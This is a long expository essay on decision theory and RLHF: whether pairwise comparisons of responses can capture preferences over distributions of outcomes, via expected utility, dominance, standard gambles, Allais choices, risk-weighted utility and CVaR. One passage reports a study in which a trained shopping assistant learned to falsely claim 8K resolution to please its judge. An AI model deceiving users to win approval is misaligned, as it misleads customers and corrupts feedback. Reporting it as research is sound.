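# Whether pairwise preference aggregation can represent preferences over outcome distributions

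## What does it mean to prefer one distribution of outcomes to another?

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one ranking or one choice. It usually uses pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one of two items is better, with no measure of how much better. Committee votes and the training of AI chatbots both rely on such judgements, mostly about things a person can inspect, such as a motion, a candidate or a written answer. Many decisions are instead about probability distributions over outcomes. For example, a company deciding which of two chatbots to release is choosing between two distributions, because neither chatbot behaves the same way every time.

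Suppose two chatbots, A and B, answer medical questions. A always gives a mediocre answer that is safe, vague and somewhat useful. B gives a good answer 99 times in 100 and a disastrous one the other time, such as a wrong dose that the user then takes. Almost everyone would rank the good answer first, the mediocre one second and the disastrous one last, but they can still disagree about which chatbot to release.

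An outcome is one fully specified result, with no remaining uncertainty that matters to the person judging it. For now, we treat the three kinds of answer as outcomes, a simplification we drop later. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes and need not involve money or a game. Assistant A is the lottery {mediocre, 1} and assistant B is {good, 0.99; disastrous, 0.01}. Ordinal information only ranks outcomes, such as good above mediocre above disastrous. Cardinal information also gives the relative size of the differences between them, for instance that the drop from mediocre to disastrous is fifty times the gain from mediocre to good.

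### One person choosing between lotteries

The standard theory of such choices goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives their four axioms in roughly this form:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who finds L₁ at least as good as L₂, and L₂ at least as good as L₃, finds L₁ at least as good as L₃.
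- Continuity: if L₂ lies between L₁ and L₃ in the person's ranking, some mixture of L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good to that person as L₂.
- Independence: if the person prefers L₁ to L₂, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves that preference in place.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that gives every outcome a number, and the person ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this expected utility is

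EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The person finds L at least as good as L′ exactly when EU(L) is at least EU(L′). Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

Multiplying u by a positive constant and adding any constant leaves every ranking unchanged, and Mongin and Pivato note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that no other change does. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, since it multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. The zero point is arbitrary on both scales, but a rise that is twice as large as another on one scale is also twice as large on the other. The theorem therefore fixes the ratios of differences in u, which is what cardinal information consists of. For the two assistants, the only ratio that matters is the drop from mediocre to disastrous divided by the gain from mediocre to good. Assistant B has the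 higher expected utility if this ratio is below 99, and assistant A does if it is above 99.

Continuity rules out refusing assistant B at any chance of disaster, even one in a billion, while still preferring a guaranteed good answer to a guaranteed mediocre one. For someone with these preferences, no mixture of good and disastrous is exactly as good as mediocre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the related case of an outcome with infinite disvalue, where the axiom fails and no real-valued u can represent the preferences.

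Independence is the axiom that makes the value of a lottery a probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Suppose both assistants run on a server that is down a third of the time, and users who arrive then get no answer. Under the axiom, a user who prefers A to B on a working server should still prefer A to B with the outages included. The choice of assistant makes no difference when the server is down, and the user faces the original choice when it is up. In general, each outcome contributes its value times its probability, regardless of what else the lottery contains. Many people make choices that violate this axiom, and some philosophers defend those choices.

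People have long disagreed about what u measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economist Maurice Allais, among others, the view that u corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. Another view, common among economists, is that u is only a convenient way to represent a pattern of choices. The dispute matters here because "strength of preference" can mean either how much better a person feels one outcome to be or how large a risk the person would run to get it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction starts from choices between lotteries, so it measures willingness to run risks. Their theorem does not settle whether u also measures felt intensity.

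The probabilities here are given as part of the lottery. Mongin and Pivato follow economists in calling this case "risk", as at a roulette table, and reserving "uncertainty" for cases like a horse race, where there are no agreed probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended expected utility to uncertainty by deriving each person's probabilities from their choices, but these probabilities usually differ between people. Comparing real chatbots is closer to betting on a horse race. Two people who disagree about assistant B may think a wrong dose is equally bad but have different guesses about how often B gives one.

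### Many people ranking known alternatives

The theory of group choice began without distributions of outcomes. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the objects of choice are social states. A social state is a complete description of the goods each person has, the labour each person does, the resources in every productive activity, and collective activities such as erecting statues to famous men. Each individual has an ordering of all such states. According to Mongin and Pivato, the natural reading of this formalism is that the individuals are certain what the alternatives are and agree on their description. Arrow also surveyed the literature on choice with uncertain consequences, in *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations* (1951), but that paper was separate from his work on social choice.

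Arrow's theorem concerns social welfare functions, which are rules that combine individuals' orderings into one group ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states five conditions on such a rule. It must accept every possible combination of individual orderings. Its result must always be an ordering, with ties allowed but no cycles. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so must the group. No one person's strict preferences may always determine the group's. The group's ranking of x against y may depend only on how individuals rank x against y, a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". With more than two alternatives and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting violates the second condition because it can produce a cycle. If three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B,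 B to C, and C to A.

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives limits the information that a group rule may use. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the independence axiom, which is about one person's attitude to mixtures of lotteries.

Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. Even if someone could measure it, he saw no way to determine how much more strongly one person must prefer x to make up for another person's preference for y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that Amartya Sen and others, by contrast, took Arrow's theorem to show that ordinal preferences provide too little information for satisfactory social choices, and that a planner may also need comparable measures of welfare.

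The alternatives in Arrow's framework can be lotteries, because the framework assumes no structure on the set of alternatives, and the theorem still applies. But the framework then makes no use of the probabilities. It treats a 1% chance of disaster and a 2% chance as two labels, as unrelated as two candidates' names, and does not represent the fact that one lottery is a slightly worse version of the other.

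### Training a model on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for shaping a language model's behavior after its initial training on text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which has three steps.

First, the developer collects comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one.

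Next, the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response to a prompt one number. The usual link between these numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)))).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the response with the higher reward has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Fitting means choosing r to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, much as adding a constant to u makes no difference. But the size of the gaps comes from how consistently annotators choose one response over the other, not from choices between gambles.

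In the last step the developer trains the policy, which is the model's behaviour described as a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Writing π for the policy and π_base for the model at the start of this step, training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution has drifted from the old one, and β sets how cheap the drift is. With no penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. With the penalty, the ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales. Halpern and colleagues point out that a large β can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift of probability, so small errors in r need not stay small.

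*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists how this differs from an election. In the standard theory, voters rank a fixed, finite list of alternatives about which they have full information. Annotators each see a few different samples from an endless supply of possible responses, and their judgments are used to score responses that nobody has yet read.

The RLHF objective is closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. A policy is a lottery over responses, and the first term of the objective is the expected-utility formula with r in place of u. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make this connection explicit in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They assume that a developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the four axioms, then derive preferences about a single prompt by comparing two models that differ only on that prompt. RLHF therefore ranks lotteries by an average,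 although the annotators compared individual responses.

A response is not yet an outcome, either. The answer on dosage matters because of what happens to the person who follows it, and the annotator can only guess at that. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) shows how wrong such a guess can be. In its experiments, a larger language model acted as both customer and judge to train a shopping assistant built on Llama-2-7B, an older open model. The customer scored −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that qualified. When the judge compared conversations as soon as they ended, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's score fell below zero. Among other things, the assistant had learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that did not have it. When the judge saw a simulated result of the purchase before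 comparing, satisfaction and score rose together. Because the judge in training was a model, the size of the effect is limited evidence about human annotators, but a study with human participants also favoured the version trained with hindsight.

Chance affects a policy's outcomes at two points, first in which response the model gives and then in what follows from that response. If r(x,y) were the expected utility of everything that might follow from response y, then the average of r over the policy's responses would be the policy's expected utility, and ranking policies by average reward would be correct. But it is not obvious that comparisons of responses can determine an r with this property.

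### Which part of the method loses information

Little of the difficulty in representing preferences over outcome distributions comes from the pairwise format. Arrow observed that if a person has a consistent ordering, their choices from pairs determine their choice from any larger set. A preference over lotteries is itself a set of pairwise comparisons between lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a cardinal utility function from such preferences without any axiom about how strongly the person prefers one thing to another.

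Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between a mediocre answer for certain and a lottery that gives a good answer with probability p and a disastrous one otherwise, with p varying between questions. If the user switches to the lottery at p = 0.97, setting u(disastrous) = 0 and u(good) = 1 gives u(mediocre) = 0.97. The drop from mediocre to disastrous is then about 32 times the gain from mediocre to good. That is below 99, so this user should prefer assistant B. This method uses only pairwise choices, and seven well-chosen questions are enough to place the switching point within a percentage point.

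So any problem must come from elsewhere, and there are four possible sources to examine. They need separate treatment because fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

1. Which items do people compare? If an annotator sees one answer from each assistant, B wins 99 times in 100, whether the rare failure means an upset stomach or a death. In a batch of fifty such comparisons there is about a 60% chance that the failure never appears at all.

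2. Does the method record strength? Whitfill and Slocum imagine three prompts. One model corrects a critical medical error on the first, and its rival has slightly better style on the other two. The rival wins two comparisons to one, though in their illustration the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2. Annotators could report strength directly, for example as a sum of money, or reveal it through choices between lotteries as above.

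3. Can an average express the preference? More data will not help if the person's preference among lotteries is not an expected value of anything, as happens when someone's choices violate independence. In that case even a perfect r, averaged over responses, ranks some policies wrongly.

4. What disappears when people are combined? Arrow's theorem limits what any rule can do with orderings alone. Complete utility functions would not remove the difficulty by themselves, because each person's u has an arbitrary scale, and adding one person's to another's requires a common unit that the axioms do not provide. RLHF combines people without any explicit rule, simply by fitting one reward model to everybody's choices. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions the result ranks responses by Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn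 alternative.

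## Does a ranking of outcomes determine a ranking of lotteries over them?

A ranking of outcomes only partly determines a ranking of lotteries over them. Suppose Maya and Tom both rank a good outcome above a middling one and the middling one above a disaster, and both choose between lotteries by expected utility. Maya's utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 0.9 and 0, and Tom's are 1, 0.5 and 0. Each can choose either the middling outcome for certain or a lottery with an 80% chance of the good outcome and a 20% chance of disaster. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 for both, so Maya chooses the middling outcome, which she values at 0.9, while Tom chooses the lottery because he values the middling outcome at only 0.5.

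Maya and Tom would give identical answers if asked to compare the outcomes themselves. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (Caragiannis, Frank and Roy, 2025) gives a similar example, comparing a lottery with equal chances of three outcomes to getting the middle one for sure. The lottery has the higher expected utility when the outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0 (0.4 against 0.2), but the lower when they have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 (0.6 against 0.8).

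### What the ranking does settle

For some pairs of lotteries, the numbers make no difference. Everyone who shares Maya and Tom's ranking would rather have an 80% chance of the good outcome and a 20% chance of disaster than a 70% chance and a 30% chance. The general condition is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good. With three outcomes, this means giving at least as high a chance of the good outcome and at least as high a chance of avoiding disaster.

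Take any two different lotteries. All expected-utility maximisers with the same strict ranking of outcomes agree on which lottery is better exactly when one of the two dominates the other. To see why, write G for a lottery's chance of the good outcome and S for its chance of avoiding disaster. Its expected utility is then

EU = u(disaster) + S · [u(middling) − u(disaster)] + G · [u(good) − u(middling)].

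This is like climbing a ladder. The person starts at the utility of disaster, climbs the lower step with probability S and the upper step with probability G. *Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (2024) contains a formula of the same kind for sums of money. For two lotteries p and q, subtracting gives

EU(p) − EU(q) = (S_p − S_q) · [lower step] + (G_p − G_q) · [upper step].

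The ranking implies only that both steps are positive. If p dominates q, neither of the differences in round brackets is negative and at least one is positive, so everyone with this ranking prefers p. If neither lottery dominates, one difference is positive and the other negative. Someone with a large enough upper step then prefers the lottery with more chance of the good outcome, while someone with a large enough lower step prefers the safer one, even though both rank the outcomes the same way. The same argument applies with more outcomes, which only add more steps.

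*Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) applies this to a planner who hands out goods by lottery and knows only how each person ranks the goods. The planner can tell that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when the first dominates the second.

The disagreement can arise even without expected utility, which relies on numbers the ranking doesn't contain. Caragiannis and colleagues propose a model in which a person sets aside a fixed share of the worst cases and judges the lottery by the worst outcome that remains. Someone who sets aside 10% judges the 80/20 lottery by its disaster and takes the middling outcome, while someone who sets aside 30% judges it by the good outcome and takes the lottery. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that one lottery does at least as well as another for every possible share exactly when it dominates the other, so the ranking leaves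 the same pairs of lotteries undecided under this model as under expected utility.

Some rules use only the ranking but can compare lotteries that dominance leaves unranked. One is the PC preference, which *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) describes as a refinement of dominance. But any such rule treats people with the same ranking alike, so it must get either Maya's or Tom's preferences wrong.

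### How many pairs stay undecided

With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point, with the chance of disaster on the horizontal axis and the chance of the good outcome on the vertical axis. The remaining probability belongs to the middling outcome. The lotteries fill a right-angled triangle. Each corner is a lottery that gives one outcome for sure, with the middling outcome at the bottom left, disaster at the bottom right and the good outcome at the top.

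A lottery dominates every point below it and to the right, and every point above it and to the left dominates it. The ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how the lottery compares with points above and to the right, which offer a higher chance of both the best and the worst outcome, or with points below and to the left, which offer a lower chance of both.

If we draw pairs of lotteries uniformly at random from the triangle, the ranking of outcomes leaves a third of the pairs undecided. For a lottery with chance d of disaster and g of the good outcome, the lotteries with lower chances of both outcomes fill a rectangle of area dg. The triangle has area ½, so the rectangle covers a fraction 2dg of it. The average of dg over the triangle is 1/12, so this fraction averages 1/6. The lotteries with higher chances of both outcomes account for another 1/6.

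Dominance settles a smaller share of pairs as the number of outcomes grows. With n outcomes and lotteries drawn uniformly at random, it settles only 2/n of pairs, or 20% with ten outcomes and 2% with a hundred. For two lotteries p and q, the differences between their probabilities for each outcome can be arranged in a circle, in rank order. These differences sum to zero, so, barring ties, exactly one starting point keeps the running total positive until the circle closes. Lottery p dominates q if that starting point is the best outcome, which has probability 1/n, and q is equally likely to dominate p. Real choices aren't drawn uniformly, and two versions of the same product may well be easier or harder to compare.

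The ranking is especially unhelpful when one option is the middling outcome for sure. That option sits in the corner of the triangle, and every lottery with some chance of both the good outcome and disaster lies above it and to the right. The ranking therefore cannot settle the choice between assistants A and B, however small B's chance of disaster.

The ranking leaves one number undetermined, which is the utility m of the middling outcome when the good outcome has utility 1 and disaster has utility 0. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent along parallel straight lines in the triangle, with slope m/(1 − m). The slope is how many extra percentage points of the good outcome the person needs in return for each extra percentage point of disaster. It is 9 for Maya and 1 for Tom, but the ranking alone implies only that it is positive. The 80/20 lottery gives 4 points of the good outcome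 for each point of disaster, which is enough for Tom but not for Maya. Assistant B gives 99, so both would choose it.

### Finding the missing number with a standard gamble

The standard gamble is a way of measuring m, and the user who switched to the lottery at p = 0.97 was answering one. The interviewer varies the chance p of the good outcome against disaster until the person is indifferent between the lottery and the middling outcome for sure. The two options then have equal expected utility, so

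m = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

The continuity axiom guarantees that such a point of indifference exists. Independence guarantees that there is only one, because it implies that a lottery between the good outcome and disaster always gets better as the chance of the good outcome rises.

An interviewer can narrow down m with yes-or-no questions, without asking the person to name it. The first question uses p = 0.5. If the person takes the sure thing, m is above 0.5 and the next question uses 0.75. If the person takes the lottery, the next question uses 0.25. Each later question halves the remaining interval. Maya would take the sure thing at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and the lottery at 0.9375, so four answers place m between 0.875 and 0.9375. Ten answers place it between 0.8994 and 0.9004, an interval 1/1024 wide.

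With more than three outcomes, each one between the best and the worst needs its own gamble. Ten outcomes take eight gambles and 80 answers, which are enough to calculate the person's expected utility for any lottery over them to within about 0.001. So pairwise comparisons of lotteries recover cardinal utility if the person satisfies the axioms and answers accordingly, but real people often don't.

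An error of 0.001 is harmless for Maya but not for someone who is very averse to disaster. Suppose a person would accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to swap the middling outcome for the good one. This person takes the sure thing in all ten questions, so the interviewer learns only that m is above 1023/1024. The slope is about a million, but these answers show only that it is above 1,023. The person would not choose the lottery until around the 20th question.

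### Why comparing sure outcomes cannot replace it

More comparisons of sure outcomes don't help determine a ranking of lotteries, even when the outcomes are finely graded. The 1,001 whole-dollar sums from $0 to $1,000 make 500,500 pairs. Practically everyone prefers the larger sum in every pair, yet people differ a great deal in the gambles they accept. Any utility function that increases with the sum fits all of those pairwise preferences.

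Inconsistent answers need not supply the missing information, because how often a person picks one item over another depends partly on how easy the two are to compare. The Bradley–Terry model treats these frequencies as a measure of how much better one item is. If a person picks an item over a second one 55% of the time and over a third 95% of the time, the model implies that the first difference is smaller. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) reports an objection that Savage raised in a letter to the psychologist Duncan Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But he doesn't hesitate between the two bicycles. If both of his slight preferences were 55%, the model would imply that he picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one only about 60% of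 the time. Even if frequencies did measure how much better one item is, it would take a further assumption to infer what risks a person would run.

### Does this utility measure strength of preference?

Maya's 0.9 came from choices between gambles. Does it also mean that going from disaster to the middling outcome matters nine times as much to Maya as going from the middling outcome to the good one? Economists argued about this kind of question after the Second World War, when von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem seemed to bring back a form of measurement that most of them had given up.

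The argument that it does goes as follows. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between x and y. Compared with the rejected toss, the chosen one gives w instead of x on heads and z instead of y on tails. If z is worse than y, the person is accepting a loss on tails for a gain on heads, and both are equally likely, so the gain seems to matter more. In terms of utility, the choice implies

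u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

According to Baccelli and Mongin, many economists at the time took such inequalities to show that the person prefers w to x more strongly than they prefer y to z.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the classic rebuttal in 1957. The inequality only rearranges the choice between the two coin tosses, so it can't mean anything more than that choice does. None of the axioms concerns the strength of preferences. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the problem with a choice between $500 for sure and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. Suppose a person takes the $500 and has utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for $0, $500 and $1,000. The first $500 then adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.4. But the cube of expected utility ranks all lotteries in the same order as expected utility does, and cubing the three utilities gives 0, 0.216 and 1, so the second $500 now adds more than the first. The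 original numbers are special only because they let us value a lottery by averaging. The person may have turned down the coin toss because a second $500 is worth less to them, because they dislike gambling, or both.

Mongin and Pivato accept this as a point of logic but think that many critics take it too far, since u may still measure strength of preference even if the axioms don't show that it does. Further axioms can tie u to strength of preference, and Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice*, give the necessary and sufficient conditions for the two to coincide, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Whether people meet such conditions is an empirical question, and it is hard to test because utilities measured from different gambles may disagree. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) found inconsistencies of this kind in an experiment with money when they assumed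 expected utility, but not when they assumed prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly.

Testing the link also requires a measure of strength that doesn't involve risk. In 1955 the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested asking about exchanges. For example, someone who owns a toaster and a floor waxer chooses between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that such choices can measure strength of preference, unlike choices between gambles taken alone. But as of 1965, Suppes and Luce knew of no experiment that had used the method.

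Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, split the utility of money into two parts. They imagine an ideal second good, a yardstick, that a person can trade against money without any risk. Let f(x) be the amount of the yardstick that is worth as much as x dollars. They also require that owning more of the yardstick never changes a person's choices between money lotteries. Under these assumptions they prove that u(x) = g(f(x)), where f captures value without risk and g captures the attitude to "pure risk". The function g must be either a straight line or an exponential of the form

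g(v) = (1 − e^(−αv)) / α,

because only these keep the ranking of lotteries the same when a constant is added to v. A positive α means a dislike of risk, and the straight line corresponds to α = 0.

The same formula shows that a standard gamble cannot separate strength of preference from dislike of risk. Suppose that, without any risk, Maya and Tom both put the middling outcome exactly halfway between disaster and good, so that the three outcomes are at 0, 0.5 and 1 on the yardstick. If Tom has α = 0 and Maya has α = 4.4, his utility for the middling outcome is 0.5 and hers is 0.9. A standard gamble would give the same two utilities if both had α = 0 and Tom put the middling outcome at 0.5 on the yardstick while Maya put it at 0.9. The split between strength of preference and dislike of risk also depends on the yardstick, which Alaoui and Penta present as a thought experiment. A real good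 used as the yardstick might well affect how willing its owner is to gamble.

The value 0.9 correctly predicts which lotteries Maya will choose, whatever explains it. The explanation matters to anyone who measures strength of preference directly and then averages the results. If Maya dislikes risk in the way just described and is asked how good the middling outcome is, Maya would truthfully answer "halfway". Someone who put 0.5 into the expected-utility formula would then choose the 80/20 lottery for Maya, who would rather have the middling outcome for certain.

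## Can one number per outcome express every attitude to risk?

Maya's utility of 0.9 for the middling outcome predicts Maya's choices between lotteries only if those choices satisfy the independence axiom. For people whose choices violate the axiom, no assignment of numbers to outcomes predicts every choice, however accurately an interviewer measures the numbers.

### Judging a lottery as a whole

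Expected utility theory attributes caution to the shape of the utility function. If someone prefers one cup of coffee to a coin toss between two cups and none, the theory implies that the second cup is worth less to them than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who would both take the single cup. The first can't tolerate more than one. The second enjoys each cup as much as the last, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at something very valuable. Expected utility theory can represent both people's preferences only with a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first, although the second person would deny that it does.

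The second person judges the lottery by a feature of the whole distribution, such as its worst case or its spread. Features like these are not averages of values assigned to each outcome. Moving one percentage point of probability from a mediocre answer to a disastrous one always lowers an average by the same amount. If a person looks only at the worst case, the first such point lowers their rating a great deal and later ones don't change it.

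The shape of the utility function also doesn't explain caution about small sums well. The encyclopedia reports a theorem that Matthew Rabin published in 2000. If an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Many people might refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion.

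Holistic rules can also rank a gamble below an option it dominates. Allais thought that people care about a gamble's spread as well as its mean, and proposed adding a term to expected utility that depends on the standard deviation and skewness. A crude version subtracts 2% of the variance from the mean. A free ticket with a 1% chance of $100 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so this rule values it at about −1 and ranks it below having nothing. But the ticket dominates having nothing, so anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer the ticket.

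### The Allais choices

Allais's best-known argument, from 1953, needs no assumption about how people feel about spread. It consists of two choices between lotteries with 100 equally likely tickets, which Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out in a table like this one (the names are added here):

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
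|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Nearly Certain | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Eleven Tickets | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Ten Tickets | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people choose Certain over Nearly Certain, and Ten Tickets over Eleven Tickets. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. For an expected-utility maximiser, the first choice means that

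u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

The second choice means that

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other, so no values of the three utilities fit both choices, even for a person who values the second million at almost nothing or dreads poverty above everything.

The pattern also appears with ordinary sums. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) recounts two experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires the same preference in both.

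### Weighting each step by its rank

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits these choices, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It starts from the ladder in the previous section, in which expected utility multiplies each step by the probability of climbing it. In Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, a function r first adjusts that probability. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

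REU(L) = u(x₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)].

The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as r(p) = p² is, the person gives proportionally less weight to benefits that arrive in fewer cases, and Buchak calls such a person risk-avoidant. (This r has nothing to do with the reward r(x,y) of a reward model.)

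Take r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million. The four lotteries then have these values:

- Certain: 1.
- Nearly Certain: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- Eleven Tickets: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- Ten Tickets: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02.

Certain beats Nearly Certain and Ten Tickets beats Eleven Tickets, as in most people's choices. The safer lottery in each pair has one more winning ticket than its rival, but squaring the probabilities makes that ticket count for far more when the chance of winning is already high. Raising the chance of at least a million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the squared probability, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

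Squaring is fairly cautious, since it gives the worse half of cases three times the weight of the better half. Mogensen quotes Buchak's view that a factor of five is still reasonable but close to the limit. In the Precis, a risky start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, slightly more than a dull job worth 4, but squaring cuts the start-up's value to 3.10.

Squaring does not, however, explain the choices over $3,000 and $4,000. In both pairs, it gives $4,000 0.64 times the weight of $3,000 (0.64 to 1 in the first, 0.04 to 0.0625 in the second), so it cannot produce a preference for $3,000 in one and $4,000 in the other. A milder function, r(p) = (p + p²)/2, can explain the choices even when utility is proportional to money. It values the sure $3,000 at 3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 at 2,880, but the 20% chance of $4,000 at 480 and the 25% chance of $3,000 at 469. The shape of r therefore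 matters as well as the overall amount of caution, and both have to be inferred from a person's choices.

In principle, pairwise comparisons between lotteries contain the whole preference, including the attitude to risk. Buchak proved that if preferences satisfy a set of axioms weaker than those of expected utility, they determine the probabilities, the risk function and the utilities, apart from the utilities' zero and unit. A list of utilities alone omits the risk function.

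### CVaR, spectral risk measures and prospect theory

Finance has its own holistic measures. Line up all the cases a lottery can produce from worst to best, and let q(t) be the utility at position t, so that q(0.05) is the utility one-twentieth of the way up. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) calls expected shortfall, is the average over the worst fraction a of cases:

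CVaRₐ(L) = (1/a) ∫₀ᵃ q(t) dt.

Suppose good, mediocre and disastrous answers have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. Assistant A always gives a mediocre answer. Assistant B gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time and a good one otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.99, but its worst 5% of cases average only 0.8. A person who uses CVaR at 5%, which compares those worst-case averages, therefore chooses A. If both assistants run on a server that fails 10% of the time, with results as bad as a disastrous answer, the worst 5% of cases are all disasters for both. The person then no longer prefers A, which violates independence.

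A spectral risk measure replaces the sharp cut-off with a weight for every position:

M(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(t) q(t) dt,

where the weights φ(t) are never negative, never rise from worse to better cases, and average 1. Equal weights give the mean, and weights of 1/a on the worst fraction a and zero elsewhere give CVaR. For costs, where high numbers are bad, the weights rise instead, as in Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, one of several proposals to use such measures in training.

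These measures are closely related to Buchak's theory. If r(p) is the total weight that φ puts on the best fraction p of cases, the spectral measure of a lottery's utilities equals its REU. For example, r(p) = p² corresponds to φ(t) = 2(1 − t). For CVaR at 5%, r(p) is zero up to p = 0.95, so a benefit that occurs in 90% of cases counts for nothing. The main difference is that finance usually applies the weights directly to money, so all of the caution comes from the weights and none from the utility function.

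Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, treats gains and losses separately. Let x₁ to xₖ be losses and xₖ₊₁ to xₙ gains, measured from some reference point such as the person's current position. Then

CPT(L) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ [w⁻(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w⁻(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)] · v(xᵢ) + Σᵢ₌ₖ₊₁ⁿ [w⁺(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w⁺(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ)] · v(xᵢ),

where an empty sum of probabilities is zero. The functions w⁻ and w⁺ distort probabilities, and v makes losses loom larger than gains. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use a version in which a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Their weighting function is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), and with γ = 0.61 it gives a 1% chance a weight of about 8%.

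The theories have different purposes. Buchak offers REU as a norm for how a rational person may choose. Prospect theory describes how people do choose, and its supporters needn't think that anyone ought to weight a 1% chance at eight times its probability. CVaR and spectral measures are tools for decision-makers, closer to norms than to descriptions. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* lets the investor's own aversion to risk determine the weights, within limits that keep the measure consistent. One limit is that the risk of two portfolios combined must never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

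### Is it a mistake to violate independence?

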